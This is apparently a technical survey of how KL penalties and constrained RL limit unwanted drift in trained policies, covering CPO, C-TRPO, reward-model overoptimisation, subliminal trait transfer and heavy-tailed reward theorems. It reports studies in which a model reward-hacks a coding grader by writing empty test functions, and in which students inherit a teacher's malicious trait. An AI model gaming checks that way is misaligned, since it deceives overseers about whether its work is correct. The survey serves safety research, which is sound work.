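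*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes in a proof that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole episodes is the sum of the divergences at each action. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. A limit of 0.01 nats is therefore much looser when it applies to each action than when it applies to the whole episode. The table assumes episodes of 1,000 steps and an event that occurs in one in a million episodes under the reference policy.

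| What is limited to 0.01 nats | Most KL in one episode | Most KL in one step | Cap on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 nats | 0.01 nats | 76% |
| The average step | 10 nats | 10 nats | 76% |
| The whole episode | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats | 0.16% |

The average here is over the steps the trained policy takes, whereas TRPO averages over the old policy's states. Achiam proved that, with TRPO's average, the share of discounted time the agent spends in any set of states changes by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance. With γ = 0.99 and an average distance of 1%, the share of discounted time in unsafe states could rise by up to 99 percentage points. Holding the rise to 1 point would require an average distance of about 0.01%.

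For language models, the classical bound on the surrogate's error grows with the square of an answer's length, but one of Li and colleagues' bounds grows only linearly. Qi and colleagues call their measure average divergence, but it is the expected sum over an answer's tokens and so covers the whole episode. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a uniform limit per token is too loose for long answers, because a change early in an answer affects everything after it. Its method, CPPO, weights the limit by a token's position and adds a cumulative budget for the tokens so far. Both constraints apply to each update separately, so they don't limit total drift across updates.

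### Putting the unsafe states into the problem

A KL budget counts harmless and dangerous changes alike, so it can keep a rare disaster rare only by preventing most other learning too. A **constrained Markov decision process** gives the agent a second signal, a cost C, alongside its reward. The agent must keep its expected discounted cost below a limit d:

J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, J_C is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. The agent may move any distance from its starting policy as long as this number stays low.

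Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built this limit into TRPO. Their method, CPO, chooses the update with the highest expected advantage under two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy and A_C is the cost advantage, which measures how much an action adds to future cost. The first condition uses states from the current policy, so it is inaccurate in the same way as TRPO's surrogate. If no policy in the trust region meets this condition, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost.

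The trust region limits the damage from this inaccuracy. After an update that meets both conditions, the true cost satisfies:

J_C(π_k+1) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which gives a possible excess of about 5,600 × ε_C. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10, and an agent that spent every step in danger would have a cost of at most 200. The guarantee therefore means little unless ε_C is tiny. The paper also derives an update that would satisfy the limit exactly, but sets it aside because its steps might be too small.

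How much a cost limit restricts the chance of disaster depends on the task. In one experiment, a point-shaped agent collected apples and had to avoid bombs during 15-step episodes, with a cost of 1 per bomb and a limit of 0.1. The chance of hitting at least one bomb can't exceed the expected number of bombs hit, so meeting the limit keeps that chance to at most about 11%. In another experiment, a four-legged "ant" robot ran in a circle for 500 steps with a limit of 10. It could meet that limit and still enter the forbidden area in every episode, if it left quickly. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) sets the cost to 1 only when a catastrophic failure has occurred, so its bound applies to the expected probability of failure. The bound holds with high probability at each update.

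### How well CPO kept to its limits

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five combinations of robot and task, training each agent 5 or 10 times. Plain TRPO broke the cost limits, so the tasks involved a conflict between reward and safety. CPO followed the limit almost exactly with the simple point agent and approximately with the others.

Its main competitor adjusted a penalty on cost during training, raising it whenever cost was too high. Cost was usually within the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. On the ant's circle task, cost looked acceptable until around the 350th update, when the agent learned to run and cost rose faster than the penalty could. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in the point tasks but could substantially reduce reward.

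A fixed penalty was even harder to set. On the same task, agents trained with a coefficient of 1 had huge costs, and agents trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

For most of these results, the researchers made the original cost stricter by adding the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a small neural network. This safety margin almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO slightly exceeded the original limit.

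### Reshaping the trust region

CPO considers the cost limit only when an update would cross it, so the agent can run straight up to the boundary and overshoot when its estimates are noisy. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the trust region itself. Their method, C-TRPO, measures distance as:

D = KL + β × [x − (m − x) ln(m/(m − x))]

Here m is the margin left below the cost limit, x is the predicted increase in cost, and β sets the strength of the barrier. With β = 1 and a limit of 0.01 on D, an agent with a margin of 5 can add at most 0.31 to its predicted cost in one update. The most it can add falls to 0.10 with a margin of 0.5 and to 0.03 with a margin of 0.05. CPO would let the agent use up the whole margin if the KL limit permitted.

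In the ideal version of C-TRPO, the distance becomes infinite at the cost limit, so an agent that starts safe can never leave the safe set. That version requires the exact cost of a policy that the agent has not yet tried. The formula above uses a predicted cost instead. Its value reaches only βm at the boundary, and a separate rule excludes any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. A further theorem shows that the agent never leaves the safe set if steps are infinitely small and gradients are exact. When a real agent exceeds the limit, C-TRPO lowers the cost to 80% of the limit before it pursues reward again.

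Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. They measured safety by cost regret, which adds up how far the expected cost exceeded the limit at each stage of training.

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3,107 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 244 |
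| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,824 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 105 |
| HopperVelocity | 1,696 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,570 | 5,513 | 117 | 186 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO cut cost regret by 70% to 91% on the first three tasks with almost no loss of reward. On the other five, the reported ranges for the two methods overlap, and C-TRPO's average was worse on two. C-TRPO therefore clearly helps robots that must not move too fast, but its benefit is doubtful for agents that must steer around hazards. P3O, a method that adds a penalty for exceeding the limit, had less cost regret than C-TRPO on six tasks, but its reward was only 0.9 on RacecarCircle and 5.7 on PointGoal.

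The 80% rule explains only part of the improvement, because C-TRPO without the rule still had less cost regret than CPO with it.

### What constraints need that an anchor does not

A plain anchor requires only a reference policy and its probabilities. CPO and C-TRPO also require a cost function, so they protect only against dangers that the developers have included in it. They also need a second learned estimate, of future cost. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to this estimate on AntVelocity, cost regret rose with the amount of noise.

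The agent normally learns about cost by incurring it, so here too it has difficulty learning to avoid very rare disasters. CPO's batches contained 50,000 or 100,000 steps. If a disaster occurs once in a million steps, about 95% of the smaller batches will contain no example of it, and the estimated cost will give the agent no reason to avoid it. Assigning a cost to more common warning signs could help, if developers know what those signs are.

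*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that methods such as CPO ensure safety only once training has converged and may break the limit before then. The regret figures above support the second claim. The paper's method aims for safety in every episode. It requires a prior model of the environment, a known bound on that model's error, and at least one policy that would be safe in every environment the bound allows. The paper argues that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge of this kind.

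The method draws many possible environments from the model and requires the agent to meet the cost limit in all of them. The proof holds only with enough draws for at least one to be close to the real environment. With an error bound of 2 and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 9,000 draws if the environment's state consists of 4 numbers, and more than 10²⁸ for the 32 numbers that describe CPO's ant. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer draws are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

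## How much reward hacking and unintended drift does a KL penalty prevent in experiments?

A strong enough KL penalty can stop reward hacking and most other unwanted drift, but in several experiments it also prevented much of the learning that developers wanted. In one 2026 coding experiment, it reduced cheating from half of all answers to none but also removed most of the gain in accuracy. Researchers kept more of the gain when they applied the penalty under only one prompt or mainly at the start of training.

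### Gold reward rises, then falls

Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training is expensive, so experimenters need a substitute for true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

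They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the original model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R:

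- Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). If the formulas hold beyond the peak, best-of-n loses its entire gain at 4 times the peak's KL divergence, and reinforcement learning at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for 60,000 answers, at about 10 nats.

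Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the proxy alone cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Gold reward then rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward, so it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Staying close to a fixed reference is supposed to make such answers rare.

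### A penalty compared with stopping early

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the researchers varied the penalty coefficient. With or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original model. A larger coefficient made the policy settle closer to the original model but did not raise the peak gold score.

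The KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance from the reference policy, because among equally distant policies, the one with the highest proxy reward scores highest on the penalised objective. That policy need not have a higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

Choosing a coefficient is therefore as hard as choosing when to stop, because both choices depend on where true reward peaks.

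The result comes from one combination of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their unpenalised runs were also somewhat restrained, because PPO discourages large changes from a recent policy. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, and the researchers could not explain why.

Collecting new feedback during training might raise the gold reward at a given distance, which the penalty did not do. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

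### Later tests of the curve

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rate as the gold measure, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to one from the dataset. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

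Gao and colleagues had found no equally simple formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats is at most:

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. In the model, rewards are independent and normally distributed.

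The budget sets the first limit. For any t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM answers. The best of n normally distributed rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln n) on average.

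For example, if p is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons support a KL budget of 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise these limits only to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. A KL budget larger than the data support cannot raise the limit on true reward, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. The results help developers set a KL budget, but they do not show whether a penalty works better than stopping early, because the experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted answers by proxy reward instead of using reinforcement learning.

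### Cheating on a coding test

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured reward hacking directly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, using a grader with a known flaw. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error. An empty test therefore got the same marks as a correct solution. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it contained such a test and an incorrect solution.

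They trained the model under a "Programmer" system prompt, the text that precedes a user's message, and compared two penalties. The ordinary KL penalty held the model to its original behaviour under this training prompt. The other, **persona-preserving regularisation**, measured reverse KL divergence only under the model's default prompt:

loss = GRPO loss under the training prompt + w × KL(π‖π_ref) under the default prompt

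Both penalties had a weight of 0.05. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means training the model with a prompt that encourages hacking and removing the prompt afterwards. The table averages the results over four system prompts, one of which explicitly forbids hacking.

| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
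| GRPO with no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | Below 0.1% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in 54% of its answers even under the prompt that forbade hacking. Under the training prompt, about nine in ten of its incorrect answers were hacks. The ordinary KL penalty eliminated hacking but kept less than a fifth of the average gain in accuracy, while persona-preserving regularisation kept the whole gain.

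Surprisingly, the second penalty worked under the training prompt, where it did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging hacks under the default prompt makes them rarer under other prompts too, so the model seldom tries a hack and gets rewarded for it.

If a hack earns full marks of 1 point and a failed answer earns nothing, the closed form for KL-penalised training gives the optimal policy's odds of a hack over a failed answer. With a coefficient of 0.05, they are e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the original model's odds. An ordinary penalty this weak could not keep the hack rare at the optimum unless the original model almost never produced it. The penalty may therefore have delayed the discovery of the hack, and longer training could give a different result.

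The test also favored anchoring to the original model, because that model never hacked. The accuracy figures are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 6.3 points. A smaller weight on the ordinary penalty might have preserved more of the gain.

The model wrote a single solution to each problem, so the experiment does not cover agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues included such agents when they compared divergences across five environments.

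### When the reward is correct

Training can also go wrong when the grader has no flaw to exploit. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty, and used a program to check the answers. The model kept improving on its training problems, but its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems held out from training, rose and then fell. The researchers call this over-optimisation, but it is a failure to generalise rather than reward hacking, because the same rule for correct answers applies in training and testing.

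Huang and colleagues resumed training from the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved just before the decline, and used that copy as the reference. They tried four penalty coefficients.

| Penalty coefficient (β) | AIME24 score during further training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly at best, then fell |
| 1 | Remained stable but did not improve |

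A penalty toward the original base model led to a rapid decline. When the reference was the best checkpoint, the only penalty that prevented the decline also prevented progress. But the researchers tested no penalties between 0.1 and 1, so one in that range could still be useful.

They attribute the decline to the use of reverse KL, which adds little penalty when the policy abandons some of the reference's correct methods. After 100 steps, larger penalty coefficients had sharply reduced reverse KL, but forward KL remained much higher.

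This explanation is incomplete, because the results were similar whether the penalty had the gradient of forward KL (k3 in the loss, as in the main experiments) or of reverse KL (k2). Both penalties are computed only on answers sampled from the current policy, so neither can correct the policy on lines of reasoning it no longer starts.

ARMOR, the method that the paper proposes, brings those lines of reasoning back. For each problem, it adds one correct answer from the reference to the answers that the policy writes. It also replaces PPO's probability ratio with a ratio of mixtures:

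ρ = (απ + (1 − α)π_ref)/(απ_old + (1 − α)π_ref)

This allows larger changes to tokens that the reference favours. Suppose the old policy gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the reference gives it 0.5. With α = 0.9 and a clip width of 0.2, the upper limit rises from 0.060 to 0.071.

The added answers kept training stable, and the model eventually collapsed without them. With the added answers and the ordinary ratio, it remained stable but reached a lower peak. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests, with each baseline score taken from the best checkpoint before the decline. QAE is another training algorithm.

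| Model and algorithm | Best checkpoint | After further training with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 | 54.3 |

Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which can inflate the gains on that test. On AIME25, which they did not use for this choice, the gains were 2.9, 0.2 and 6.4 points. With QAE, scores on two tests of general knowledge and science fell by 1 to 2 points. The experiments support continued training on the reference's correct answers, but the size of the benefit varies with the algorithm and model.

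### Traits hidden in training data

Drift can occur without any reward. In **subliminal learning**, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that appear unrelated to that trait. A teacher with a particular preference or fault writes lists of numbers, and researchers remove any visible trace of the trait. A student trained to produce similar lists still acquires it. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model.

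Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty against this effect in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on up to 10,000 of them. This was supervised learning, in which the student imitates examples, so the test measured trait drift, not reward hacking. They then asked the student eight open-ended questions, sampled 20 answers to each, and used a larger model to judge whether the answers were misaligned. The table gives averages over three runs.

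| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, weight 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 99.9% |

A penalty weight of 2 removed two thirds of the misaligned answers and lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. A weight of 5 removed almost nine tenths and lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. Accuracy here measures how well the student reproduced its training sequences, which also carried the trait, so it is a poor guide to how much the penalty would impair a model learning a useful skill.

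The corridor method in the last row penalises only the unwanted trait. Liu and colleagues tracked the trait with a single number, calculated from the log-probabilities that the model gave to a fixed set of answers. They applied a penalty only when this number moved outside a narrow band around its original value. The method reduced accuracy very little here, but developers must know which trait to look for. Its result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. A Llama model acquired almost no misalignment even without a penalty, so the evidence that either method reduces misaligned answers comes from Qwen alone.

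Another set of experiments found a much smaller downside. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a preference for a particular animal and had them write step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned five student models on these solutions with **liminal training**, a forward KL penalty that stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data (epochs), then declines to zero.

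The average probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal rose by 3.3 percentage points without the penalty and 0.9 points with it. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K improved by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty, while three of the other models gained slightly more.

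Yanagisawa and colleagues also compared penalty schedules. A penalty in the first epoch alone gave a better balance of accuracy and trait suppression than a constant penalty, and a late penalty gave a worse one. Part of the early penalty's advantage may come from the measure, which averaged the trait over all of training, including the period when the early penalty was at full strength. The average therefore does not show how much of the trait remained at the end.

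The penalty can also limit how far a habit spreads to other prompts. In a test based on OpenAI's goblins, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model then mentioned them in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When they added a forward KL penalty under the default prompt, the rates became 61% and 4.5%. In a supervised reward hacking experiment, the same penalty reduced hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7% but left it at 74% under the training prompt. Hacking almost disappeared under the training prompt too in the reinforcement learning experiment, where the model had to discover the hack itself rather than learn it from examples.

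Confining a trait to one prompt is useful only if developers do not want that trait elsewhere. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied nine cases in which the same examples taught one trait that should spread and one that should not. In one case, the examples gave harmful advice in French about extreme sports. The researchers wanted the model to answer in French on every subject without becoming generally harmful.

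Riché and colleagues applied a KL penalty on unrelated, ordinary instructions and compared it with three existing methods, including inoculation prompting. The penalty performed worst overall, even though they chose the best of three coefficients for each case. The confidence intervals were wide, however. The largest coefficient was also only 0.1, so a stronger penalty might have done better. They argue that the problem is the method itself, because a penalty on unrelated text discourages the model from speaking French there just as it discourages harmful advice.

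## How can a policy stay close to the reference and still behave badly?

A policy can stay within a small KL divergence of its reference and still behave badly in at least two ways. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true reward. If the reference is a model trained to imitate people, a policy can stay close to the model while doing things those people would never do. Both results are theorems, but the evidence that they describe real language models is partial. They matter because most RLHF systems as of 2026 still use KL divergence from a reference policy as their main restraint, as Lambert notes.

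### Heavy tails make huge rewards cheap

Let F(x) be the chance that an answer's reward exceeds x when the reference writes the answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call the reward heavy-tailed if, for every c > 0,

e^(cx) F(x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A reward is heavy-tailed if F(x), the probability that it exceeds x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 is light-tailed, and about one draw in 22,000 exceeds 10. A Pareto distribution with F(x) = 1/x² is heavy-tailed, and one draw in 100 exceeds 10, while one in 100 million exceeds 10,000.

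Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε. The proof constructs P from Q by multiplying the probability of every reward above a high threshold t by the same factor and scaling down the rest.

The Pareto distribution shows why this works. Its mean is 2, and rewards above t average 2t. Raising the chance of exceeding t from 1/t² to 10/t therefore adds about 10/t × 2t = 20 to the mean, whatever t is.

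| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | After | Mean reward, after | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 22.0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew. As t rises, the probability needed for the same gain falls in proportion to 1/t. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks. With the exponential distribution, the logarithm grows as fast as t and offsets the fall in probability. Raising the chance of exceeding t to 10/t increases the average by about 10 points and the divergence by about 10 nats, even at t = 10,000.

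Theorem 2 generalizes the contrast. Under a light-tailed distribution, limiting the KL divergence also limits how much the mean can rise, and the maximum rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For the exponential distribution, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.15.

Theorem 3 extends the first result from rewards to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, and in RLHF the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore multiply the probability of every text that scores above t by the same factor. Its divergence from the reference then equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

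### What happens to the true reward?

In the second row of the table, 999 answers in 1,000 come from a policy almost identical to the reference. If true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly rise. The "catastrophe" is that optimisation produces a huge proxy score without improving true reward. The remaining answer in 1,000 is dangerous only if a high-scoring text can do serious harm.

The theorems show that such policies exist, not that training finds them. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the normalising sum Z in the closed form for the optimal policy is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues say the result then depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit than the divergence is to shrink to zero. If both grow, true reward might still improve.

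They are more pessimistic when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to reach a target. They argue informally that optimisation will then tend to sacrifice the quality of the policy's ordinary answers. Suppose hacks supply 20 of a policy's 21 points of average proxy reward, and the quality of its ordinary answers supplies the other point. Making the hacks more extreme increases the divergence, so the policy has to move closer to the reference in some other way. Halving the quality of its ordinary answers loses half a point, while halving the frequency of hacks loses 10.

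### The favourable theorem and its assumption

The proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero (Theorem 4).

When the true reward V and the proxy's error X are both normally distributed, the closed form multiplies each answer's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V, so the policy ends up with the same true reward as if the proxy had no errors. If V has a standard deviation of 2, its average rises by 4/β, so halving β doubles the gain.

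Gao and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where gold reward rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails in practice, because answers that a reward model badly overrates may have features that people dislike. The exploit in the business-plan example is one such case.

Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient are not. Suppose V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For answers with V between −1 and 1, the error is normally distributed with a larger spread, and for all others it is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the middling answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push the average of V above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher scores still favour the middling answers with V close to 1.)

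The same division between heavy and light tails appears when KL divergence is not involved. Theorems 5 and 6 cover a policy that accepts any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, again with independent errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of accepted answers returns to its starting value if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward. It grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough.

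A simulation of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, was consistent with this. When errors were normally distributed, true reward kept rising with n. When they were moderately heavy-tailed, true reward usually peaked at an n between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined. When they came from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, true reward never rose clearly above zero.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

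Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. One outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

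Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored only a few points above a typical answer, and Llama's probability of generating it was about e^−1340. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

This suggests that errors in these two models are light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the total score. Other reward models may differ, and a better search might find higher scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

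Kwa and colleagues had to induce this failure deliberately to observe it in training. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward. To form the proxy reward, they added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to steer the KL divergence toward 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the". Later its output was almost entirely "the", and its proxy reward passed one billion. The run shows that an adaptive penalty can fail under heavy-tailed errors, but it does not show that the policy stayed within 0.5 nats of the reference.

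### Bounding the reward

Capping each answer's reward removes the problem. If developers clip rewards at 100 in the Pareto example, an event that occurs once in 1,000 answers can add at most 0.1 to the average. A program that marks answers right or wrong already caps the reward, so this argument does not apply to it. Ordinary reward hacking is still possible, as in Zhao and colleagues' LeetCode experiment.

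The ceiling on reward has to apply to each answer. Maximising a bounded function of the average reward, minus a KL penalty, makes the problem worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing its divergence from the reference, and heavy-tailed errors in the reward let it do this while keeping the average high.

Clipping rewards can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, and a clipped reward penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

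The other response is to change the divergence. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the Pareto example, χ² is about 100 in every row of the table, so moving to a higher threshold no longer reduces the penalty.

A limit on Rényi divergence provably also limits the gain in proxy reward if large rewards become rarer at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a scale factor, for some θ > 0. This covers some heavy-tailed rewards, those with θ below 1, but not Pareto-distributed rewards, whose tails are heavier still. The bound is also loose, since at order 2 and θ = 0.5 it permits a gain of at least 8.9 times the reward's scale even when the divergence is zero. It limits only the proxy reward, so it does not show that the true reward improves.

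### An imitation is not the person imitated

None of these replies helps if the problem is the reference itself. Developers usually have only a model trained to predict what people write, not the policy they trust, such as that of a careful person. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty toward such a model may fail to control a capable agent, even if the people the model imitates would always behave well.

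The first difficulty is that neither the imitator's training nor the agent's KL penalty limits KL(agent‖person). Training the imitator to predict people keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, which is forward KL with the imitator as the trained policy. The penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small.

Suppose a person never wipes a disk, and an imitator of that person wipes it in 0.5% of cases. The KL divergence from person to imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that wipes the disk in 0.5% of cases is at zero distance from the imitator but at infinite distance from the person. If the agent is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat, it could wipe the disk in 30% of cases.

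A better imitator would give the act a lower probability, but it cannot rule out everything the person would never do. In a situation unlike any in its data, a sensible predictor has to spread some probability over many actions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can then look for the action with the highest reward and take it often.

### Why simple behaviour stays possible

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that combines every computable model of the data. Each model starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so models with shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator ξ averages these models' predictions, weighted by how well each has predicted the person so far.

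Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that computes x. Theorem 1 concerns an event E that occurs for the first time, such as the file-managing agent's first disk with over a billion files. For any target v below the best achievable value, there is a policy that does better than v from then on and whose total divergence from the imitator is at most:

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) bits

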